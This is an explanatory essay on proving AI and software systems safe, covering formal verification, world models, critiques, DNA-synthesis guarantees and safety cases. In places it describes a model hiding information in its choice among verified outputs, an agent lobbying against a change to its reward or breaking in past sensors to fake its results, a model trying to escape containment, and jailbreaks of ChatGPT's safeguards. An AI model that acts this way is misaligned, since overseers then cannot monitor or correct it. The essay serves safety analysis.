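Ordinary programs are easier to verify than networks, because programmers can write them with a proof in mind. The best-known example is seL4, a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that controls how other programs can use the computer's memory and processor. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Klein and colleagues used Isabelle to prove that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows. The kernel therefore never crashes or writes past the end of a block of memory, provided the proof's assumptions hold.

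The first proof assumed that the processor, the compiler and some hand-written low-level code worked correctly. Later proofs removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. Others showed that the kernel keeps programs separate when engineers configure it properly.

This separation could make the earlier proof about the robot's speed limiter more useful. On an ordinary operating system, a faulty route planner might overwrite the limiter's memory. A verified kernel can prevent this, so engineers don't have to verify the planner to rely on the limit. But if someone configures the system to let the planner command the motors directly, the kernel will allow it.

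Such proofs have taken a lot of work. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code, and its proof had about 200,000 lines. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on reusable tools, whereas designing and writing the kernel took about two.

### AI systems that write proofs

Finding a proof takes far more work than checking one. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a proof checker called MetaMath that needs only about 300 lines of Python. A person can trust a proof that passes such a checker without trusting the AI system that wrote it. Tegmark and Omohundro connect this to *proof-carrying code*, George Necula's 1998 idea that a program should come with a proof that it meets certain rules, and that the computer should check the proof before running the program.

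The search for a proof grows exponentially with the proof's length. If a proof has 40 steps and each step has two options, there are about a trillion possible proofs. If an AI system can find a halfway point and prove each half separately, it has to search only about two million. Human programmers divide their work in a similar way, because they usually have an informal reason why each part of a program works.

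AI systems have improved quickly at this search. Tegmark and Omohundro report that automatic provers could prove 56.5% of the theorems in MetaMath's library in 2020 and 82.6% in 2022. Ammann writes that the success rate on miniF2F, a benchmark of mathematics problems, rose from 26% to 63% in one year.

In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked for a program and a proof that it meets the specification. Their benchmark has 12,504 specifications. The success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. Dafny's automatic solver fills in many steps that a Lean user normally has to spell out. On the easier task of verifying existing Dafny programs, the best success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

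Even a 27% success rate can be useful, because the checker rejects any program that hasn't been proved, so failed attempts only waste computing time. If each attempt had an independent 27% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 79% of the time. But a model that fails once on a difficult problem is likely to fail again, so extra attempts probably help less than this.

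### The specification as the bottleneck

Tegmark and Omohundro divide producing verified software into four steps: finding an algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. AI systems are making the last two take less work. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specification, with AI systems helping them notice what they have left out.

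Suppose someone asks an AI system for a program that sorts a list and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and its proof is very short. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. A human programmer would probably understand this without being told, but a system searching for any program with a valid proof may find the empty-list program first.

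Some specifications are already available. When an AI system translates a program from C to Rust, for example, the specification can require the new program to behave the same way as the old one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives this as a near-term application, along with rules against certain kinds of security weakness. But an equivalent program also has the old one's mistakes. To remove them, developers have to work out what the old program was meant to do, and its code is only partial evidence of that.

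Security claims vary in the same way. A proof that nobody can log in to a computer without a password needs a description of that computer's software and of what an attacker can do, while a proof that a program will never damage any other computer on the internet needs a description of every computer it might contact, including undiscovered weaknesses.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The same problem arises when a system affects people and physical objects, so a proof about those effects needs a model of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* uses the world model, specification and verifier introduced earlier, and ranks versions of each by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

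| Component | Weak version | Stronger version | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | An opaque simulator trained on data | Cause-and-effect models that experts have fully checked | No model needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | Human judges' intuitions | Hand-written rules for a few properties | A complete account of what people want in every situation |
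| Verifier | Improvised tests | An estimate that becomes correct with unlimited computing time | A proof short enough for people to read |

Engineers can mix these versions, for instance by using a precise model of a robot's brakes and a much looser one of the people around it. The system they verify can include an AI agent that nobody understands, because the verifier can check each output before anyone acts on it. They may also be able to specify safety for the whole system when they can't specify it for a part. For example, nobody has a formal definition of a correct pedestrian detector, but "the car doesn't hit anyone" is easier to define.

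The world model can set limits on what people might do instead of predicting exactly what they will do. For example, it can allow a pedestrian to walk in any direction at any speed up to 2 m/s. The verifier then has to show that the robot is safe whatever the pedestrian does within those limits. Ammann calls this a *sound overapproximation*, meaning that the model includes everything that could happen and some things that couldn't. As a result, the robot may have to stop for movements that no pedestrian would make.

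A model can still be wrong, and the framework includes a simple way to allow for this. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps, 37% for 10,000 steps and 0.005% for 100,000 steps. A guarantee for years of operation therefore requires either an extremely accurate model or some method of correcting errors along the way.

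Ammann describes a design that needs only short predictions. An advanced controller may act as long as a simpler backup controller could still bring the system to safety afterwards. Suppose a robot travels at 10 m/s, can brake to a stop within 10 m and makes a decision every half second. When it is 16 m from a wall, continuing until the next decision would leave 11 m, which is enough to stop, so the advanced controller stays in charge. At the next decision, continuing for another half second would leave only 6 m, so the backup controller brakes immediately. The verifier predicts only half a second ahead, but the robot never hits the wall if the braking model is right.

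### The claim that proof is the only way

Tegmark and Omohundro make the stronger claim that provable safety is the only way to guarantee that people keep control of AI systems more intelligent than humans. In their proposal, AI systems write code and proofs, and secure hardware runs only code that comes with a proof. Drones, DNA-synthesis machines and the processors that run AI would all work this way. The hardware would also detect tampering and erase its secret keys. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said the aim was to make harm impossible "according to the laws of physics".

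They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every situation that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property cannot be proved, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently capable AI system may find.

This argument is reasonable for a finite computer that the axioms describe completely, but it doesn't apply directly to the physical world. If the axioms give no minimum strength for the robot's brakes, for example, nobody can prove that it will stop, even though the real brakes may be strong enough every time. The missing proof shows only that the axioms don't settle whether it will stop. Even for a finite computer, a proof may exist but be too long for anyone to find.

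The argument does give a reason to distrust safety claims based on testing when someone is looking for weaknesses. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though testers had examined it for months. However, the paper presents proof as one part of a wider portfolio and doesn't claim that proof is the only way to get a quantitative guarantee.

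### The case against

Andrew Dickson, one of the critics Ammann replies to, argues that these proposals confuse proofs about software with guarantees about the world. NASA's engineers used formal verification on the landing computer of the Perseverance rover, which reached Mars in 2021. In a passage Ammann quotes, Dickson points out that this work covered the software's internal design but not the descent through the atmosphere or the possibility of a short circuit in the computer.

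The gap is wider in biology. Engineers have good equations for brakes, but nobody has comparable rules for how an unfamiliar virus will affect a human body. Dickson adds that even with a complete set of rules, predictions would require detailed data about the starting state. In 2024, researchers published a 1.4-petabyte map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, and a whole brain is about a million times larger. The framework paper acknowledges in a footnote that physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

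The specification is also hard to write, because whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next, and people disagree about borderline cases. Designers can substitute something easier to measure, but *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* itself warns that a capable system may find ways to satisfy the substitute while still causing harm.

For these reasons, Hatfield-Dodds thinks the framework only moves the problem. Instead of persuading others that a system is safe, researchers have to persuade them to trust the model by which it was judged safe. He would prefer researchers to spend that time working out specific threats and what could be done about each.

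He also doubts a proposal to avoid dangerous agents by building *tool AI*, which answers questions but doesn't act. A user could turn the tool into an agent with a short loop of code that repeatedly asks it which action to take and then carries out that action.

### The replies

Defenders of the framework accept many of these limits. Ammann says it suits well-understood fields where chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as power grids and supply chains. She doesn't think it can make chatbots safe. The framework is also meant for AI systems that aren't capable enough to discover new physics on a computer, since one that could might exploit effects that the world model leaves out.

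Dickson charged that the approach promises a failure rate of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that the specification can include a probability of harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* supports him, since it allows bounds on probabilities as well as proofs that harm can't occur. The charge fits Tegmark and Omohundro's paper much better, because they write about harm that is provably impossible.

According to Ammann, the model doesn't need complete data about its starting state either. If the specification is that a machine stays below 50 degrees, engineers only need a correct upper limit on its temperature, not an exact prediction. This answers the demand for perfect data only where someone can find a limit that is both correct and low enough to be useful. A limit of 500 degrees would be easier to prove, but it wouldn't show that the machine stays below 50.

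Ammann's most practical argument is for verifying the software that runs infrastructure. Software without exploitable faults would protect power and water supplies from attacks by people as well as AI systems, and AI-written proofs could make such software affordable. The break-in at Hugging Face started with an unknown flaw in the software that supplied packages to a test environment, so verifying that kind of software might prevent some similar incidents. Hatfield-Dodds supports this work but says it can't replace making AI systems safe.

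Even verified outputs could carry hidden information. If 1,024 designs all meet a specification, an AI system can pass on ten bits by choosing among them. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the solution is unique, so that the system can only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. A commenter on her post noted that the system's response time could convey more. Few practical tasks have a single correct solution, so Ammann also suggests a weaker rule that limits how much information the choice can carry.

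In the same discussion, Hatfield-Dodds accused the programme's supporters of changing the scope of their claims. He said they discuss narrow fields that exclude natural language when defending its feasibility, but the risks from general AI when arguing for its importance. This is a fair criticism of the programme as a whole, since much of what current AI systems do involves language and the open internet. He also said that monitoring a system at run time would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That objection is weaker, because the guarantee depends on the world model, and a monitor can detect when the model is wrong.

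### A DNA-synthesis machine that makes nothing dangerous

Both sides use DNA synthesis machines as an example. These machines build DNA from a written sequence, and someone might use one to make a dangerous virus. Supporters have proposed three quite different guarantees.

| Proposal | World model | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| Risk limit | How molecular structure leads to disease | The risk of harmful use stays below a set limit |
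| Cell-entry test | How viral proteins interact with the surface of human cells | The sequence contains no protein that could get a virus into a human cell |
| Approved list | The machine, its software and ways to tamper with it | The machine makes only sequences on the list |

The risk limit comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The verifier would be an AI system that rejects any DNA sequence unless its risk is provably low. This version needs the most ambitious world model, because the same sequence could be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving DNA safe for humans would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The limit would also have to be very strict, because small risks add up over many orders.

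As a first step, Ammann proposes testing only whether a virus can enter human cells, which she notes it must do to infect anyone. She is replying to Dickson, who had argued that nobody can predict how harmful a virus will be without simulating a whole human body. Ammann says it may be enough to model each viral protein against each protein on the cell's surface, within a patch about 100 nanometres in radius. For a virus with ten proteins and a cell with 3,000 kinds of surface protein, that would be 30,000 pairs. The verifier would reject any sequence for which it couldn't rule out cell entry, including some useful gene therapies.

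This is far more manageable than simulating a body, although Ammann says the full system is beyond current capabilities. Its soundness depends on whether the pairwise test can catch viruses that use several surface proteins at once. HIV, for example, usually needs a second receptor as well as its main one. The specification also leaves out toxins, which can do harm without helping a virus enter a cell, and bacteria that cause disease from outside cells. Covering those would require more tests, each with its own world model.

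Omohundro says he and Tegmark meant a biosafety board, not the machine, to decide which DNA is safe. In his version, the board approves a list of sequences, and the machine refuses to make anything else. The verifier then has to prove that the software compares each order with the list correctly, and that nobody can bypass the check. Comparing two sequences of letters is simple, so present methods can easily handle that part of the proof. Proving that the hardware resists every physical attack is much harder.

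The approved list makes the proof easier because the board decides which sequences are safe. If the board approves a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine will make it and the theorem will remain true. Someone might also order several approved pieces and join them into a dangerous sequence elsewhere, unless the board has considered every combination. The list would also slow research, because any new sequence would need approval first, and there are about 10^18 possible sequences of only 30 letters.

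Dickson points out that under all three proposals, a buyer who receives a valid proof still has to know that it describes the machine in the laboratory. Ammann suggests using cryptographic signatures to link the proof to a particular machine, along with tamper-resistant hardware. The buyer then has to trust whoever made and inspected that hardware.

### ARIA's programme

Hatfield-Dodds called the framework "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another participant replied that the main papers were less than two years old and that projects funded by ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, would provide tests.

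ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) set out the plan for these projects. Technical Area 1 included work on how the methods would fit into society. It also funded the development of a language for world models that could represent both probabilities and outcomes to which nobody can assign a probability. Technical Area 2 was to build the AI systems, and ARIA expected to give all of the area's funding to a single large research effort.

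The August 2024 version also relaxed the proof requirements for Technical Area 2, which had focused on sound bounds, which are never lower than the true risk. ARIA added estimates that are guaranteed to become correct only in the limit, provided that developers also train the system against attempts to find its errors. The programme then covered levels 7 to 9 on the framework's 0-to-10 scale for verifiers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says that strong guarantees need at least level 8. At level 7, an estimate may still be too low whenever someone stops the calculation, and the theorem doesn't limit how far off it is.

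## Judging a claimed guarantee

A buyer who hears that an AI system is provably safe has to find out what the proof shows and how much of it applies to the system on sale. In MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, Muehlhauser explained that no system is provably safe in the strongest sense, because nobody can be completely certain that a specification covers everything people care about or that a complex proof contains no error. He still valued proofs because they are more precise than any other method and complement testing. For very capable AI, he wrote that a system with a proof might work and one without a proof definitely won't. His argument shows that proofs add confidence, which supports the first claim but not the second.

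Six questions help to find the gaps between a proof and a safe system:

1. What object is the theorem about: a formula, a design, source code or a running machine?
2. What property does it state?
3. What does it assume about the world, including anyone who might attack the system?
4. Who or what checked the proof?
5. How did anyone show that the running system matches the proved one?
6. What would reveal that an assumption had failed?

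### The object and the property

*BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018), a paper on proofs about secure software, points out that a proof applies only to a formal model of a system. Researchers usually call a system secure if it withstands an attacker with stated powers, but other people take the word to mean that it withstands every attack. In February 2018 Google listed more than 8,300 pages that mentioned the seL4 kernel alongside terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project explained on its website that its proofs did not guarantee this. Even Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, spent about a week understanding seL4's main theorem well enough to prepare two lectures on it.

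Sometimes the theorem is about a different product from the one in use. In 2018 Dowling and Paterson proved a security result about a modified version of WireGuard, a protocol for encrypted network connections. They had added a message to the protocol so that they could use standard methods of analysis. Outsiders could not tell from the proof whether the original protocol was secure. Murray and van Oorschot use Virgil Gligor's term "dangling proof" for a proof about a protocol that nobody has implemented.

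The security proof for WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks, did not cover a property that the network's security depended on. Researchers had proved that the WPA2 handshake, in which a device and a router agree on an encryption key, keeps the key secret and confirms both identities. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found that an attacker could replay one of the handshake's messages and make the device install the same key again. This reset a counter, so the device reused secret numbers that it should have used only once.

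A simple cipher shows why reuse is dangerous. Suppose a device adds a secret digit to each digit of a message and drops any tens. If the secret digit is 7, a 3 becomes 0 and a 5 becomes 2. An attacker who knows that the 0 stood for 3 can work out the 7. If the device uses the 7 again, the attacker can also read the 2 as a 5. The attack on WPA2 never exposed the key, so both proved properties still held. The theorem didn't include the requirement that a device install each key only once.

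### What the proof assumes

In 1979 Michael Rabin published an encryption system with a proof that anyone able to decrypt its messages could also factor a large number, the product of two secret primes. Mathematicians believe that factoring such numbers is infeasible, but nobody has proved it. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that the system was also vulnerable if an attacker could trick its owner into decrypting a text of the attacker's choice.

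Rabin's system encrypts a message by squaring it and keeping the remainder after division by n, the product of two secret primes. Decrypting means finding a square root, which is easy only for someone who knows the primes. Suppose n is 77. An attacker picks 10, squares it to get 100, and sends the remainder, 23, to the owner of the primes to decrypt. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave a remainder of 23: 10, 32, 45 and 67. The owner can't tell which one the attacker started with. If the owner returns 32, the attacker subtracts 10 to get 22, and the largest common factor of 22 and 77 is 11, one of the secret primes. If the owner returns 45, the same steps give the other prime, 7. The trick works half the time, so the attacker can repeat it until it succeeds.

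Rabin's theorem is true, and the attack depends on it. Anyone who can decrypt can factor n, and the attacker uses the owner's ability to decrypt. The formal requirements didn't cover an attacker who could do this.

Murray and van Oorschot separate assumptions that operators can control from those they can't. For example, the proof that seL4 stops programs from leaking information to each other requires operators to turn off the kernel's delivery of interrupts, which are signals from hardware devices. A buyer can check that setting. Operators can't control attackers' abilities or the physics of their hardware. Researchers may be tempted to make a proof work by assuming a weaker attacker. Many proofs also assume that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it, but in a Rowhammer attack, a program changes cells by repeatedly accessing others nearby.

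### Errors in the proof

In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a digital signature scheme called OMS, with a proof that it was secure. Two years later, Hwang and colleagues showed that anyone could easily break it. The four-page proof of one theorem contained an error that nobody had noticed.

Gwern, in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, collects many similar mistakes. Ralph Boas, who edited *Mathematical Reviews*, reportedly said that most new results in the papers it reviewed were true but perhaps half the proofs were wrong. Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's papers for a collected edition, and all but one of the theorems survived without major changes. An error in a proof therefore doesn't usually mean the theorem is false, although it did for OMS. Gwern acknowledges that this evidence is anecdotal, so it doesn't give a reliable error rate.

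Machine checking helps most with long proofs. If each step of a handwritten proof has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, a 10,000-step proof has about a 63% chance of containing at least one. In a 2005 comment that MIRI quotes, Yudkowsky observed that if a formal system is consistent, a 10,000-step proof in it is as reliable as a 10-step proof. This assumes that the checking program works correctly, and people still have to judge the theorem itself.

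### From the proved system to the running one

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Pedro Fonseca and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three distributed systems (programs that run across several computers) that had machine-checked proofs. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Most were at the edges of the verified code, where it exchanged data with unverified software. The researchers found no errors in the verified protocols, which suggests that the proofs had worked where they applied. They then built a tool for testing the edges of verified code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

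A gap in the model can have the same effect. In November 2012, researchers finished proving that the seL4 kernel could stop separate programs from passing information to each other. They warned that the proof might miss a channel through some part of the processor that the kernel never reads. Within a month of that warning, their colleague Anna Lyons found such a channel on the type of processor the proof covered. The kernel did not clear a small piece of processor state when it switched between programs, so one program could leave a signal there for the next. The team then used a much more detailed model of the processor to look for others.

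Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, follows an AI agent design with proved properties from its model to a building. People can replace the agent's reward function through an input terminal. Whenever they do, a correction term compensates the agent exactly for the change in the reward it expects, so it has no reason to influence their decision. In a simulated car factory, an agent without this term lobbied people to delay a switch from petrol to electric cars, while the agent with the term never did. Holtman also proved that, if the terminal meets certain conditions, the agent is indifferent to who controls the terminal.

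The proof covers every environment that the model can represent, but it treats the computer running the agent as a mathematical object that nothing can damage. Holtman describes two ways to narrow the gap between the model and the real machine. Designers can make the model more realistic, for instance by replacing an agent that knows its environment with one that must learn about it with limited memory. They can also make the real machine behave more like the model. Holtman's design puts the computer in a separate building with five metres of mostly empty space around it. Sensors monitor this space, and the agent loses reward if anything enters.

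Suppose honest work earns the agent 10 points per step, and the reward function caps its reward at 20 points per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, honest work is worth 1,000 points, and breaking in to fake the production count is worth at most 2,000. A penalty of 2,000 points removes the incentive to break in, as long as the agent expects the sensors to detect it. Holtman imagines an agent that paints pink polka dots on a robot and wrongly predicts that the sensors have only a 0.027% chance per step of detecting the robot. If the robot spends seven steps in the building, the expected penalty is less than 4 points, compared with a possible gain of 1,000.

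The penalty would have to be about 530,000 points to outweigh that gain. But a huge penalty could lead a capable agent to stop making cars and put all its resources into guarding the computer, which might endanger people who never meant to attack it. Holtman considers the polka-dot mistake unlikely and notes that engineers could test for such errors in simulations. It is harder to estimate the risk that the agent will speed up production in a way that makes the factory explode.

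Bridge designers also have to decide when a design is safe enough. They might require the calculated force on every beam to stay below a third of the steel's strength. This safety factor of 3 allows for variations in the steel, which manufacturers measure, and for oscillations in the wind, which are hard to predict. The number comes from what Holtman calls a *safety culture*, the written and unwritten rules by which an industry makes decisions under uncertainty, and not from a theorem. He expects industries that adopt very capable AI to extend their existing rules to cover it.

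### How much confidence remains

Suppose a proof shows that the chance of harm is at most one in a million if its assumptions hold, and they are 95% likely to hold. If they fail, the proof gives no limit, so a cautious calculation has to treat harm as certain in that case. The overall bound is

0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05000095,

or about 5%, which is 50,000 times the advertised figure.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point about rare disasters in *Probing the Improbable*. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument about its probability is sound, then

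P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

A risk assessment usually reports only the first probability on the right, P(X given A). If that probability is far smaller than the chance that the argument is flawed, it is a poor guide to the real risk. Gwern draws the same conclusion for mathematics, since any error rate above zero limits how confident people can be about extremely rare events.

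The table shows how different improvements would change the 5% bound.

| Improvement | Overall bound |
|---|---|
| None | 5.0001% |
| Tighten the proof from one in a million to one in a billion | 5.0000% |
| Raise confidence in the assumptions from 95% to 99% | 1.0001% |
| Cut the chance of harm if they fail from 100% to 10% | 0.5001% |
| Make both of the last two improvements | 0.1001% |

Making the proof a thousand times tighter hardly changes the result. Limiting the harm after an assumption fails is the most helpful single improvement here, because it cuts the second term by a factor of ten, while the extra confidence cuts it by a factor of five. Designers could limit the harm with a backup system, but only if the backup doesn't depend on the same assumption. Emergency brakes, for example, help little if the floor is too slippery for the ordinary brakes.

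The 5% is an upper limit on the risk, because a system may stay safe even when an assumption fails. The 95% is uncertain, and Murray and van Oorschot doubt that anyone can measure such probabilities reliably without a great deal of data. If the true value could be anywhere from 90% to 99%, the limit could be from 10% down to 1%. They also note that researchers don't know how much a proof is worth once one of its many assumptions has failed.

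### Safety cases

A proof needs other evidence to support its assumptions, and a *safety case* brings that evidence together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes it as one way developers of the most advanced AI can explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

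In a safety case for the warehouse robot, a proof could support the claim that the speed limiter never commands the motors to exceed 2 m/s. Tests could support the claim that the motors respond accurately, and regular measurements could support the claim that the floor has enough grip. A gap in any of these would weaken the conclusion that the robot is safe.

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run for a frontier model. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

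*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 at the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives more detail. The documentation has to cover how the developers train the model to behave well, how they contain it, and how they monitor it. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. OpenAI also wants a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone discovers a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new security flaw.

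These rules mostly address the fourth and sixth questions, about who checks the argument and what happens when an assumption fails. The evidence comes mainly from tests, isolation and monitoring, because nobody has a formal proof that a frontier model will behave well. Formal proofs could still support narrower claims, such as that a piece of isolation software blocks all network traffic. The leaders with a veto all work for OpenAI, but the guidelines give auditors enough access to check the case.

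In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases. It also described training frontier models without live internet access and having its strongest models try to break out of their containment. OpenAI wrote that the break-in at Hugging Face showed why it shouldn't rely on isolation alone. In the calculation above, monitoring can lower the chance of harm after isolation fails, as long as the model can't defeat both in the same way.

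The commentator thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the September proposal would be a large improvement if OpenAI fully implemented it, but might not be enough. OpenAI later suggested that every company should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models pass set capability thresholds. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the proposal left open how to enforce this requirement. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on how well a model predicts text, but outsiders can't verify the scores the company has published.

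### Applying the questions to one claim

Suppose a manufacturer advertises an AI-controlled warehouse robot as provably safe, with less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of injuring anyone.

A buyer who asks for the theorem learns that it covers the braking controller's source code and a model of the robot's motion, but not the neural network that plans the robot's routes. This omission is acceptable if every motor command has to pass through the controller.

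The theorem states that the robot will stop before it reaches anyone its laser scanner has detected, as long as at least one of its two brakes works. It doesn't cover falling parcels or people who trip over a stationary robot, so the manufacturer advertises more than it proved.

The manufacturer got the one-in-a-million figure by multiplying the two brakes' chances of failing in a year, each at most 1 in 1,000. Multiplying them is correct only if the brakes fail independently. If there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that a maintenance mistake disables both, the risk is about 100 times higher.

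The buyer then asks engineers to estimate how likely each assumption is to fail during a year:

| Assumption | At first | After improvements |
|---|---|---|
| The floor has enough grip | 2% | 0.2% |
| The scanner detects everyone | 2% | 0.4% |
| The brakes fail independently | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Nothing bypasses the controller | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| The proof and the installed code are correct | 0.2% | 0.2% |
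| Total | 5% | 1.6% |

The chance that at least one assumption fails can't exceed the total, even if the failures are related. The manufacturer can therefore defend a bound of about 5% at first.

Isabelle checked the proof, but only the team that wrote the theorem has read it, so the buyer asks an outside engineer to confirm what the theorem means. The engineer finds that the robots run a later version of the software, with a new driver that passes scanner readings to the controller. Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs at interfaces like this one, between verified code and the code around it. So the engineers' estimate of 0.2% for the proof and the code holds only if the manufacturer tests the driver and repeats the proof for the new version.

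The robot measures how quickly it slows each time it brakes, which would reveal a slippery floor, though perhaps too late. A grip test every morning would catch most problems earlier and reduce that risk to 0.2%. The scanner is the robot's only way to detect people, so nothing would reveal that it had missed someone. Adding a heat sensor would reduce that risk to 0.4%, and disagreements between the two sensors would show when one was failing. With both improvements, the bound falls to 1.6%, which is still 16,000 times the advertised risk.

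The manufacturer also has records of 300 robot-years of operation without an injury. If the risk were 1% per robot-year, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no injuries in that time. The records are therefore fairly strong evidence that the risk is below 1%, if the buyer's warehouse resembles the earlier ones. The records also cover falling parcels and other accidents that the theorem leaves out.

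The manufacturer could therefore defend a narrower claim, that a robot will stop before reaching anyone it has detected if at least one of its brakes works and the floor has the grip the proof assumes. It could also claim that the robot's overall risk of injuring someone is probably below 1% per year.
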